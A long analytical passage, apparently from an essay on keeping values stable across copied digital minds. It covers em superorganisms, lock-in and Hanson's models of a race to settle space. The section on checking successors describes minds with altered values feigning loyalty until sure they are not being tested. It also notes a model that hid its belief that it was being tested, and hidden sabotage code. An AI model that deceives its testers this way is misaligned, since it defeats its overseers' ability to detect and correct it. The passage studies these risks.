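A simpler approach is to stop a mind before it has time to change. Shulman's superorganisms replace each worker, after a limited time, with a fresh copy of a tested saved state, so drift never builds up beyond one working period. To test that state, the makers give copies exhaustive psychological examinations, put them in staged situations, and monitor the emulation software directly. Unlike human employers, they can start the same mind from the same moment thousands of times, and no copy remembers what happened to the others.

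The arrangement depends on ems that accept deletion. Shulman thinks several outlooks would lead an em to accept it, including the view that leaving a close copy is as good as surviving. An em who rejects that view might still put a cause first. Shulman imagines a soldier willing to die for her country, who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He also argues that self-interest could produce loyalty among copies. Suppose an em cares only about its own future selves, splits into two, and cares equally about both. It does best if they care equally about each other, because otherwise they may fight over what it leaves them. So it has a reason to train its descendants to be loyal to each other, even though it never felt any loyalty towards its own siblings.

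Shulman expects this routine to make workers more productive, so keeping their values fixed would raise output rather than lower it. People tire and get bored, and they produce nothing while asleep. If an em works 12 hours a day and averages 60 units of output an hour, it yields 30 units per hour of computer time over the whole day. If the same em produces 90 units an hour when fresh, a copy that starts fresh, works for one hour and then shuts down yields 90, or 75 if it spends the first ten minutes learning the job. Deleting each copy after its hour keeps output high and also prevents its values from drifting. For longer jobs, an em could first study the material, and its makers could then save its new state and start a series of short tasks from it.

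He regards this as a one-off gain and thinks the ability to keep improving workers could matter more. Experimenters need to delete failed versions to free computers for the next trial, which is easy if those versions don't object. Some of the resulting methods would suit only the mind the experimenters developed them on. The more such methods there were, the greater the lead a large family of copies would gain, because outsiders couldn't use its discoveries.

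Shared values would also help a family profit from those discoveries. An improved em that copied itself freely would soon drive its own wage down to subsistence and recover little of what the research had cost. Companies could try to prevent this with patents and copyright, but the temptation to pirate a worker would be far greater than to pirate a program. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying without legal enforcement, since each wants the group to prosper.

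Shulman's most disturbing example is a military standoff between two powers. Either could wipe out the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals on the attacking side would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the same losses as routine deletions and run replacements on captured hardware. If he is right, a lineage with stable shared values could be dangerous to its neighbours as well as productive.

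### Hanson's reply

Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) disputes both how easy it is to keep values shared and whether it is necessary. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small, unchanging file that takes almost no resources to install in every part of a large system. He doubts that anyone can separate the values of a large mind from the rest of it so easily. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

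He supports this with a pattern from biology and human organisations. Successful systems often enforce loyalty and common values on a small scale, but much less on a large one. The parts of one animal's brain agree more than the members of its species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy to maintain and brought enormous benefits, one would expect to see more of them at larger scales. This evidence is suggestive, but families and nations have never been able to copy a member exactly, and Shulman's argument assumes that ability.

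Hanson objects that resets reduce innovation. If one central em sends out only brief copies, most of what they learn disappears with them. If the copies live longer, one might become an expert in tax law and another in shipping, and there may be no easy way to merge them into a single mind with both sets of skills. The makers could choose the copy that does best on average across all tasks, but it might be much worse at each task than that task's specialist.

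He expects testing and training for loyalty to have drawbacks too. Genetic and cultural evolution have adapted human minds to life in loyal teams over a very long time, and people are already good at it. Pushing them further towards the ideal of a "borg" (the hive mind in *Star Trek*) would probably weaken some other ability, perhaps mental agility.

Hanson thinks ems could get most of the gains Shulman describes more easily through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and more efficient neighbours often displaced them, yet farming economies didn't need every farmer to share the same values. Ems have a further advantage, because an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. It might accept that the copy will start with certain resources, and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer.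 Competition would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thinks this requires much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop unrelated ems from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to copies of the same person should take little extra effort.

Hanson also thinks Shulman takes the argument too far. Even if the benefits of sharing more values outweigh the drawbacks, he expects groups with common values to become somewhat larger than they are now, not to grow until one of them covers a civilization. He concedes that, because training is expensive, all the workers in some range of tasks may well be copies of a single, intensively trained em, and that these copies will find it a bit easier to agree. A reader of Hanson's post added that common values help only if they are the right kind, since copies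 who each put their own survival first would gain nothing as a superorganism.

### What resets do for a lineage's values

Shulman makes a good case that, in some kinds of work, preventing drift through experience sacrifices little. If a task is short and needs no memory of earlier tasks, a reset loses nothing and may raise output. Hanson's reply doesn't refute this, and his concession about copies of one trained em comes close to accepting it. He is more persuasive about work in which experience accumulates, such as research, management or a long friendship with a client.

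The size of the handicap then depends on how much of the work suits short-lived copies. Suppose 70% of an economy's work does, and resets reduce output by a tenth in the other 30%. Regular resets would then reduce A's total output by 3%. In the earlier example of a thin-margin economy, that loss would leave A's workers unable to pay their rent. With a comfortable margin, A would survive but slowly fall behind. Neither Shulman nor Hanson estimates how much work is of each kind, and the proportions could easily decide the outcome.

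Saving an em again after it has learned something useful weakens Hanson's objection, because the next copies start with the new knowledge. But learning has changed the em, so the tests on the old state don't cover the new one, and A has to check it as it would any other successor.

Resets don't give A an edge over B, even where they raise output. B is indifferent to what its workers value, but it wants high output, so it can also use fresh copies for short tasks. Its workers' values would then stay fixed by accident. For this kind of work, A's handicap falls to about zero, which helps A a good deal. But only the benefits of trust would reward A for keeping values fixed, because they require copies to want the same things. Hanson's point about contracts weakens that reward. Contracts do nothing to keep A's descendants fond of music, but if B's workers can cooperate under them while their values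 drift, B gets most of the benefits of a superorganism without needing shared values.

A reset also preserves only the values of the saved state, which somebody has to choose. In Shulman's account, experimenters repeatedly replace the template with whichever version performs best. A superorganism could therefore keep the values of billions of workers identical at any given time and still end up, after a hundred new templates, with values its first member would have hated. Shulman sees this danger and proposes carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first ems, in the hope that benevolent ones will form the superorganisms that prevail.

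### Institutions that could keep their goals for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman later co-wrote, concludes that an institution run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because founders die and have to delegate to people with desires of their own. Artificial minds need not age, and their designers could in principle make them more single-minded than any human official. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the intended goals, but suggests that enough time and effort would probably solve this.

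One proposal for dealing with drift extends the idea of resets. Systems that frequently return to a well-tested state handle routine tasks. A task that needs years of context goes to a system that keeps its memories, while other systems with less context watch and retest it. These supervisors may not understand everything it does, but they might prevent anything catastrophic. For novel or momentous decisions, the institution wakes a completely reset mind with the original values and explains the situation to it. Because the explanation could mislead, the institution can wake several copies, brief them differently, and let them argue.

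Some drift might come from ideas instead of errors or habits. An institution could respond by keeping its AI systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, which would end progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that no situation arose that its original values didn't cover. The authors describe these as extremes, and note that an institution that stopped inventing too early might not leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Taking all the options together, they think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

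One critic in the discussion of the summary pointed out that an institution could keep its values and still apply them wrongly. A civilization devoted to happiness might come across a persuasive argument for a new way to produce twice as much of it. If the argument depended on a flaw in reasoning that all its AI systems shared, they would fill the universe with something that wasn't happiness, while believing that they were keeping to the plan. Finnveden replied that a careful civilization could repeat its thinking under many different conditions and have many reviewers check the arguments. This would be unlikely to catch a flaw that all the reviewers shared, just as a vote can't correct drift when all the voters drift in the same direction.

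The critic also argued that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much it sacrifices. If the only way to lock in values sacrificed 99% of what the universe could have contained, it would be odd to describe lock-in simply as possible. Finnveden and colleagues don't estimate how much their methods would sacrifice. They mostly have in mind an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily, and can therefore tolerate some waste. Every method on the list would put a lineage with rivals at some disadvantage. Consulting a reset mind takes time, supervisors use computers that could have been running workers, and a ban on dangerous ideas would exclude some profitable ones.

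Even a dominant institution might not preserve its values as faithfully as it could. The reader who asked about storage suggested that it might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times the effective storage in the meantime. Finnveden thought this unlikely in most cases. An institution whose aims were easy to satisfy would have plenty of resources left over for safety, while one with unlimited aims would see that most of its resources lay in the future and protect its values even more carefully. An institution that cared much less about the distant future than about the present might still accept the risk.

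The paper also suggests that values might stabilize without special effort if technology matured, people stopped dying of old age, anyone could give AI systems any goal and keep it fixed using few resources, and systems with different goals were equally good at gaining resources. The last two conditions amount to assuming that the handicap c is close to zero. The paper shows that a lineage that doesn't have to hurry can probably keep its values fixed over immense periods, but leaves open how much a lineage that does have to hurry would give up to do the same.

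### Checking a new design

Resets don't help with a redesigned successor, because A wants it to be different. A bit-by-bit comparison with the old version would reveal a huge number of changes but not which ones affect what the successor wants. A has to infer the successor's values from its behaviour or internal workings, and both methods can fail.

Even an imperfect test would help a lot. Suppose A tests every version in the earlier example, where each alteration had a one-in-ten chance of changing an em's values. If A catches nine out of ten bad versions and never rejects a good one, about 1.1% of the versions that pass will have changed values. The chance that the em's values survive ten alterations rises from 35% to about 90%, though it still falls below half after 63. A lineage that will go through thousands of redesigns would need a far better test, or a way to undo mistakes. Assadi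 mentions that people might reset AI systems to an earlier state if their goals drifted. That works only if somebody notices the drift while those who still hold the old values have the power to act.

Staged situations can fail as tests if the subject realizes what is happening. An em whose maker has trained it in a world of constant copying and testing would have good reason to suspect a test, and one with altered values could behave loyally until it was sure that it was at work. Looking inside the mind would help if the testers could understand what they saw. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text, and found cases where Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test and didn't say so. But Anthropic's researchers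 have moved away from trying to explain such models completely, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down.

Assadi raises a more general doubt about whether advanced AI systems could understand one another's code. If those systems resemble much larger versions of present machine learning, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than human brains are to humans, so sharing it might not prove their intentions. Assadi is writing about bargaining between rivals, but the same opacity would hinder a lineage that wanted to inspect its own successors. Being an AI wouldn't by itself give A insight into how a learned mind works.

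Even code that people can read may hide its purpose. Assadi cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers tried to hide malicious behaviour in software that looked innocent to expert judges. Entrants had to write a program for nuclear inspectors that would report only whether an object was similar enough to a reference object to count as a nuclear weapon. The winning entry changed the number of bytes that the program analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a weapon. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept. The trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does, though people can still misunderstand what they have proved.

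The contest involved a programmer who wanted to deceive. A lineage that inspects its own designs faces deliberate deception only if some of its designers have already drifted from its values, or if a successor hides its aims. Honest designers can make mistakes, but they don't deliberately hide them. Early checks matter more than later ones, because a deceptive successor that passes inspection may design and test the next one.

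Assadi allows that the dominant systems of the future might redesign themselves to be easier to read and modify, even if opaque learned systems were more efficient. A lineage that did this to protect its values would have slightly slower successors, in addition to whatever it spent on tests. The loss of speed would permanently reduce its growth, and the effect would compound. However, Assadi's reason for expecting such redesigns is that transparency helps agents cooperate. If customers and allies insisted on dealing with minds they could read, B would have to accept the same loss of speed or do without those customers and allies.

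## Why would a race to settle space reward speed above all else?

Customers and allies can hold lineage B back only if B needs them. Settlers at the edge of an expanding wave of colonies might need nobody. Empty territory lies ahead of them, and if nothing travels faster than light, an authority far behind them can't catch up. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson concludes that after such a race had gone on for a very long time, the settlers at the front would be those who moved outward at the highest speed they could sustain, whatever they gave up to do it.

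### How the wave moves

Hanson pictures space as nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars, where useful resources are concentrated. A seed, which could be a small self-reproducing probe, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony builds more seeds and launches them at oases farther out. Many fail or hit grains of dust on the way. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an empty oasis keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an oasis nobody has reached against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed.

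Three quantities determine how well a colony replaces itself. R is the stock of resources it can put into seeds when it launches. C is the cost of each seed. A is mortality, which Hanson measures as the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight on average. The expected number of seeds that reach the next destination, which he calls generational growth, is then

G = R / (C × A).

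R rises with the time a colony spends growing, C rises with the speed and toughness of its seeds, and A rises with the distance they fly. A colony can therefore always raise G by growing for longer, but its descendants then arrive later.

Suppose a new colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every 10 years. Its next target is 20 light-years away, and it must send 1,000 seeds for one to survive. Building up enough resources takes ten doublings, or about 100 years, and the flight takes another 200 years at a tenth of light speed. The front therefore moves 20 light-years about every 300 years, an average of 6.7% of light speed. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), a model of settlement among moving stars, calculates the front's speed the same way, dividing the length of a hop by the sum of the flight time and the time needed to launch the next probe.

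### Why only one seed per oasis survives

Let x be the distance between one generation's oasis and the next, and T the time from one landing to the next. Hanson's condition for a stable leading edge is that colonists there choose the strategy that

maximizes x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

If G stayed below 1, the colonists would die out, but aiming for more than 1 would slow them down. Suppose a colony waits 10 extra years and launches 2,000 seeds, so that two survive. Its descendants could double in number every generation, but each hop would take 310 years. Rivals who launched after 100 years would soon be far enough ahead to occupy the oases those descendants needed. In general, if settlers at the front could regularly do more than replace themselves, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, still survive, and pull ahead.

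Selection therefore pushes G down to 1, meaning that on average one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter, Hanson compares this to a plant that scatters thousands of seeds and leaves one mature successor. A curved front changes the result slightly, because each generation has a larger surface to cover and colonists must slow down a little to fill it.

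Among competing ems, the lineage that multiplies fastest takes over, but at the edge of a wave of settlement, a lineage that multiplies faster than it needs to loses its place to one that moves outward faster.

### What a little spending does

Now suppose that lineage A, which loves music, spends a tenth of each colony's resources on music just before launch, while B spends everything on seeds. Each of A's colonies must accumulate 1,111 seeds' worth of resources instead of 1,000, which takes about 1.5 years longer and makes A's front about 0.5% slower than B's. If each colony instead launched 900 seeds on time, an average of only 0.9 would survive. After 100 generations, A would have one colony at the front for every 38,000 it started with.

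A's handicap is only 0.5%, partly because two-thirds of the cycle is flight, which spending at the oasis doesn't prolong. But the delay recurs at every stop, so after 200 hops B's settlers reach each new distance about 300 years, or a whole generation, before A's. They can then spread sideways into the oases that A was about to reach.

If B's front moves k times as fast as A's, B can take up to

√(k² − 1)

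light-years from the side of A's front for each light-year that A advances. With k at 1.005, that comes to about a tenth of a light-year. A patch of A's front 1,000 light-years across, with B all around it, would close after about 5,000 light-years, or 75,000 years. A would keep the oases it had already settled, but it would have no colonies left at the leading edge.

| What a colony does | Delay in each cycle | Front slows by | Front lost on each side per 100 light-years |
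|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a thousandth of its resources at the oasis | 5 days | 0.005% | 1 light-year |
| Spends six months checking its seeds' values | 6 months | 0.2% | 6 light-years |
| Spends a tenth of its resources just before launch | 1.5 years | 0.5% | 10 light-years |
| Spends a tenth of its income from the day it lands | 11 years | 3.6% | 27 light-years |

Spending early does more harm than spending late, because it also removes the growth that the resources would have produced. The ground lost, shown in the last column, shrinks much more slowly than the delay does, falling only tenfold when the slowdown is cut a hundredfold, from 0.5% to 0.005%. These figures assume a smooth front, but in practice luck would make the boundary between A and B wander. Luck could easily outweigh a handicap of a few days or months per cycle in a short race, though even small handicaps could remove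 A from the edge if the race were long enough.

### Tough seeds, late launches and long patience

In Hanson's model, colonists at the edge would spend heavily on seeds that are more likely to survive. If the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year of flight, a seed that is twice as hard faces half that risk, and its chance of survival rises to the square root of what it was, for example from one in 1,000 to about one in 32. A colony should therefore be willing to spend up to 32 times as many resources on the harder seed. The advantage is far larger on more dangerous flights, where Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard.

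Because of the same sensitivity, anything that makes a seed more fragile is a disadvantage. Cargo that raised the risk per light-year by 1% would increase the number of seeds needed from 1,000 to about 1,072 and delay the launch by a year.

Hanson finds that, when the risk per light-year is constant, racers wait to leave until their colony's growth starts to slow. In the example, about half the remaining seeds die with every 2 light-years of flight. Ten more years of growth doubles the number of seeds, so about as many survive a hop 2 light-years longer. Flying the extra distance takes 20 years, so the colony gains 2 light-years in 30 years, which is the front's average speed. If braking and setting up at each oasis takes a further 20 years, the average falls to 20 light-years in 320 years, but the extra growth and flight still add 2 light-years in 30 years, which is faster. The colony should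 therefore keep growing until its resources become harder to exploit and each doubling takes long enough to remove that advantage.

Hanson suggests that settlers with such preferences would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed, reversing the historical trend towards faster growth.

His colonists are also extremely patient in one respect. Once the wave has settled into a steady shape, they value a landing only by how close it is to the leading edge. They would value a project that produces nothing for 3,000 years and then delivers two seeds to the edge, by then 200 light-years farther out, twice as much as one seed at the edge today. They would value a seed that arrived 3,000 years late at an oasis near home far less, because the wave would have moved on.

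Colonists could therefore still spend centuries on careful research, or on checking their successors, if the resulting increase in speed more than made up for the delay. A check that only protects the founder's love of music would delay them without making them faster later.

### Falling behind

Many colonists would fall behind the leading edge through bad luck. A seed might land late or at a poor oasis, and such delays add up. Hanson gives these stragglers particular attention because most settled space eventually lies far behind the front. If the active zone at the front were 100 light-years deep, 97% of the settled volume would lie behind it once the wave had spread 10,000 light-years.

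The 1998 model gives stragglers the same preferences as their ancestors at the edge, so they keep trying to catch up. Their main difficulty is congestion. If U is the value of a landing at one oasis, then

U = G × Q × U′,

where Q is the chance that a seed finds its destination empty, and U′ is the value of landing there. At the leading edge, Q is 1. If others already hold half the oases ahead and seeds can't tell which, Q is one-half. A colony must then deliver two seeds for each one that settles, which in the example takes another 10 years of growth. Better instruments help. If seeds always recognize an empty oasis and mistake an occupied one for empty only a tenth of the time, Q rises to 91%.

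Colonists behind the edge therefore stay longer at each oasis, accept a wider range of oases, and put more resources into finding unoccupied ones. They launch more seeds and, if seed hardness is fixed, launch them at lower speeds. Each generation tends to fall further behind the edge than the last. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson adds that stragglers would seek out risk, preferring a small chance of catching up over a safe journey at moderate speed.

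Even so, there is a limit to how slowly they are willing to grow. They would leave many slow-yielding resources untouched. If launching seeds had used up an oasis's capacity for rapid growth, any colonists still there would want to leave as soon as possible. Hanson likens the wave to a wildfire that burns kindling to ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

In 1998, Hanson argued that such a wave could have passed our solar system long ago without leaving obvious signs. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that matter around each star intercepted less than 1% of its light, so nobody seemed to be using most of the stars' energy. The model would explain this if large solar collectors took too long to recover the resources used to build them. It also predicts used-up oases, wrecked seeds and a distant wall of fresh activity, none of which anyone has observed. A quiet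 sky is no evidence for the model, because we would also expect one if no civilization had ever begun to expand.

Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of settlers, with very different preferences, could follow the first and live on what it rejected. A second wave that set out from the same place at about the same time, at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half its volume. The 1998 analysis largely leaves out these slower settlers, which Hanson calls perhaps its most serious omission.

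### The colonists who stay put

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson applies the model to our descendants a million years from now. He assumes that they will not have died out or met aliens, that within half a million years they can send seeds several light-years, and that technology will by then have nearly stopped improving and be available to almost everyone. No seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one quick voyage, so the fastest way to travel far is to stop often at oases along the way. Each oasis has a limited stock of quickly usable resources, and neighbouring oases gain little by developing them together. Hanson also assumes a form of defence dominance, in which even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would use trying to take it, though long-range weapons might still destroy it.

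He estimates "at least a 5 percent chance" that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. This claim is modest because it allows for a 95% chance that they won't, and even if they do, they might describe only the small minority who live near the frontier.

The chapter also revises Hanson's 1998 expectation that few colonists would remain behind the wave. By 2008 he thinks it likely that some launches would leave a little capital behind, and that a few colonists at those oases would give up the chase and stay. If this happened at every oasis, the whole region would soon be well developed, and even if it happened at only a few, the colonists there could grow and send seeds to the deserted oases around them. Either way, the region would become "lively and full".

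As the table shows, leaving a thousandth of a colony's resources behind delays the next launch by only about five days in 300 years, so competition for the edge selects only weakly against it. Because defence is easy, the first colonists to stay at an oasis could hold it indefinitely. Long after the front has passed, the mix of colonists in a region would then depend mainly on which lineages had been at the edge, how often each left settlers behind, and how soon those settlers began to spread. Hanson concludes that these colonists' strategies could be somewhat arbitrary, since they would reflect details of how colonists pass on their behaviour that nobody can now foresee.

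If the stay-put colonists' behaviour is arbitrary, their final values may be too, so the race might not determine which values prevail across most of settled space. This is only partly reassuring for lineage A, because the stay-put colonists would still be descendants of winning racers. Thousands of generations at the edge might have replaced A's lineage or altered its values, so its love of music might be lost before it could shape the settled regions.

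The arbitrariness might not last, either. *After the games are over*, a simulation study of plants or animals spreading into new territory, found that slow movers became more common in a place after the front had passed. If moving fast made organisms less successful in crowded conditions, a uniformly slow type eventually took over. Hanson likewise allows that local selection could in time favour some kinds of stay-put colonists over others. But in biology, newcomers can displace residents. If established oases are almost impossible to conquer, selection behind the front would mostly have to act within each oasis or on oases that are still empty.

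### What the race requires

The result depends on settlers having varied strategies that their descendants inherit, settlement continuing for many generations, technology no longer changing, and no one holding property rights to space beyond the settlement frontier.

Animal studies offer some evidence for the effect of variety and inheritance on speed. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through a series of identical habitats. In some invasions, they disrupted the process by which the farthest-moving beetles collect at the front and breed with one another. After 10 generations, the undisturbed invasions had spread 8.9% farther, and their progress varied 41 times as much between trials. *Living on the Edge*, a review of research on invasion fronts, describes cane toads that evolved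 longer limbs and greater endurance as they spread, which increased their speed fourfold.

These cases show that fast movers can quickly gather at an expanding edge and evolve to be faster. The variability among the beetles also suggests that chance strongly influences how any one race turns out. But genes mutate and recombine in every generation, whereas digital seeds could carry error-corrected copies of their instructions. Selection would then act only on the variety present at the start, plus whatever colonists deliberately introduced. That might still be enough, because a few fast lineages could eventually take over the edge even if everyone else had no interest in racing. Hanson similarly argues in *The Great Filter* that it takes only a few individuals to try to fill a new niche.

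Settlers who moved in hops of 20 light-years could go through about 5,000 generations while crossing the Milky Way, far more than if they launched directly to distant targets. But the expansion of the universe limits how far any race to settle space can go.

The assumption of fixed technology matters because, if technology were still improving, a later departure could overtake an earlier one. *Space races* shows that waiting is worthwhile if the delay is shorter than the flight time saved by the extra speed. On a 20-light-year hop, raising a seed's speed from 10% to 11% of light speed saves 18 years, so a colony should be willing to wait up to 18 years. While such improvements keep coming, the race can reward settlers who invent things more than those who give up luxuries. Richer latecomers could also overrun early racers, which is why Hanson thinks effective coordination becomes much harder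 once growth and innovation near Earth slow down.

If settlers could own oases before reaching them, they would have much less reason to hurry. But Hanson argued on a mailing list in 1998 that competition between whole regions would not remove this pressure, because each region would still fear falling too far behind its neighbours. Wei Dai asked whether this would matter only at the borders, leaving the interiors relatively untouched by the wave. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out. The 2008 chapter describes how colonists along one path of settlement could form a "thread" that keeps outsiders away and avoids sending two seeds to the same oasis. A thread that wasted fewer seeds could slowly take over more of the front. Competition would then favour loyalty within each thread as well as speed, and shared values might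 help to create that loyalty.

Finally, colonists' choices must affect their speed. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, if stars move faster than a front of probes could, the fastest stars carry the settlement outward, and saving resources at an oasis would do little to speed it up. Slow travel can also make it unwise to exhaust an oasis. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) simulated civilizations as either parasites that exhaust their host worlds or mutualists that look after them. The mutualists did better when interstellar travel was slow, much as slow-breeding species tend to do well on remote islands. The parasites won only above a critical speed, which was close to the record speeds of human spacecraft at the time. The study treats even this speed as hard to reach because it takes so much energy per ton, and infers that mutualists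 dominate the galaxy. That inference seems weak for a mature interstellar economy with small seeds, because the seeds in the example travel at a tenth of light speed, more than a hundred times faster than any spacecraft humans have launched.

### From fast behaviour to changed values

None of these results requires anyone's final values to change. Hanson assumes that all colonists have the same preferences about where and when their descendants land, then derives their best strategy. Those colonists might love the frontier for its own sake or want territory where they can hold concerts later. If both kinds launched the same seeds on the same day, selection at the edge could not favour either.

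Hanson goes further in his 1998 paper, concluding that settlers at the leading edge would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay" there. But the paper leaves "selection-induced drift in colonist preferences" for future research. In 2008 he writes about "personalities", which include strategies, goals, plans and other tendencies. One personality could therefore beat another because of a habit, even if both ultimately wanted the same things.

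He considers two ways colonists might store those tendencies. They might inherit simple habits, such as launching a fixed number of years after landing. Selection would then adjust the habits, and colonists would respond poorly to unfamiliar conditions. Alternatively, some colonists might want to win the race above all else and calculate the best way to do it. Even if only one or two started out like this, their descendants could dominate the edge after enough generations. The race would then have spread locust-like values from the few who already held them, without converting anyone else.

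The race changes which values are common at the edge only if some values slow their holders down there. A love of music slows colonists if they use resources on it before they launch, or if protecting it delays them. It doesn't slow them if they can put off the music until the race no longer matters and can preserve the instruction to do so with almost no resources or delay. Values change within a lineage only through drift or a deliberate trade, and Hanson's model includes neither.

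*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Hanson's argument to values. It predicts that selection within a civilization will be much stronger than selection between civilizations, unless the civilization locks in its values before the race changes them. In that case, selection can act only on differences between civilizations. The essay presents the strength of both effects as very uncertain and dependent on which values are competing.

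One of the essay's examples contrasts agents who value spreading for its own sake with agents who object to causing "space pollution". Someone who wants the stars left as they are can't join the race without destroying part of what they want to protect at each step, whereas a music lover could in principle adopt every habit of the fastest settlers and still want music afterwards.

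## How long can an expansion race go on?

A slow lineage disappears from the leading edge only if the race lasts long enough. How long that takes depends on the difference in speed between the rival fronts and on how often settlers stop to grow and launch again. If checking successors delays every launch by six months, two stops on the way to a distant galaxy add one year to the journey, while 100 million stops add 50 million years. More stops also give drift and selection more generations to act in.

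### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and produce much less happiness, or even misery. If the Locusts were bound to capture nearly everything, little could be done for the future, but an even split would be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. Shulman argues that an even split is realistic because the Eudaimonians could expand at almost full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using their resources for happy lives.

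The Eudaimonians' handicap would be the extra instructions each probe carries. Any probe that can land, mine and build more probes needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Shulman guesses that instructions for what to do after the race would add perhaps a billionth to this. Since the data would weigh very little compared with the engines, shielding and factory, the probe might travel only a trillionth slower. While the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by 0.01 light-years, which light crosses in under four days. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more. The instructions could simply be to obey orders that arrive later, so they wouldn't need to define happiness.

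Shulman's numbers are guesses, but other estimates support them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that a gram of diamond built from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10^22 bits. They put the connections in a human brain at 100 terabytes, so a founder's mind would weigh about 16 billionths of a gram. That is half a billionth of the mass of the 30-gram self-copying machine they propose sending to other galaxies. With the same launch energy, carrying the mind would slow a machine travelling at 99% of light speed by about one part in 100 billion. This is ten times Shulman's figure, but the machine would carry a complete mind that could answer questions its founder never foresaw. The lineage could instead keep its full speed by using half a billionth more energy.

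These estimates leave out the time it takes to test redesigned successors before launch.

### How far the faster side has to chase

Shulman accepts that any speed penalty would be ruinous if unclaimed resources went on for ever, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Suppose lineages A and B start 10 light-years apart and launch on the same day. A has a 10-light-year lead in the direction away from B. If A is slower by a fraction s, B makes up that lead after

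10/s light-years,

and A gets nothing beyond that point. A front that is 0.5% slower, as in the earlier example of settlers who spend a tenth of their resources on music, loses its lead after 2,000 light-years. A front that is slower by a trillionth keeps some of its lead for 10 trillion light-years.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth now could only ever reach a limited part of the universe. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is stretching the space between groups of galaxies, and in the long run the distances between them will double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. A ship that travels at a constant fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of the distance,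 so at 10% of light speed it could reach only a thousandth of the volume.

| A's speed penalty | Distance at which B makes up 10 light-years | A's final share of reachable space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 light-years | Almost nothing |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years | Almost nothing |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years | 3% |
| One part in 10 billion | 100 billion light-years | 44% |
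| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years | 49.9% |

The table assumes that both sides travel close to the speed of light, that luck has no effect, and that B's probes can fly straight past A's territory. If B had to go around it, stopping at oases on the way, a 0.5% handicap would remove A from the front after about 65 million light-years, which is still short on this scale.

The horizon therefore protects A only if its penalty is below about six parts in 10 billion. Shulman's penalty of one trillionth is well below that limit, and so is the penalty from the weight of a founder's mind. A six-month check at every stop stays within the limit only if there are few stops. With a lead of 10 light-years, A can tolerate about ten years of delay in total, or 20 such checks.

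Without a rival, A would have little reason to hurry. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A million years spent perfecting tests of successors' values would lose only 0.02%. After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others, and a civilization that had stayed at home would be confined to the 55 galaxies of our Local Group.

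All this assumes that dark energy keeps its strength. If it weakened only moderately, expansion would continue to accelerate and the reachable region would still be finite. If the acceleration stopped for good while expansion continued, Ord finds, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits one model of fading dark energy to data on galaxies, exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang. The fit gives a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. However, that percentage depends on the model's starting assumptions, and the universe does not collapse in the best-fitting version of the model. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) calls a collapse a "remote possibility", and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea 2026) reports evidence that the acceleration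 continues.

If the universe collapsed, the race would end at a fixed date. Accelerating cosmic expansion instead sets a fixed limit on how far settlers can go. Small penalties could compound indefinitely only if the universe expanded forever without accelerating. Even then, Ord notes, most matter might decay before anyone reached it, and settlers would eventually run into other civilizations.

### When burning resources stops paying

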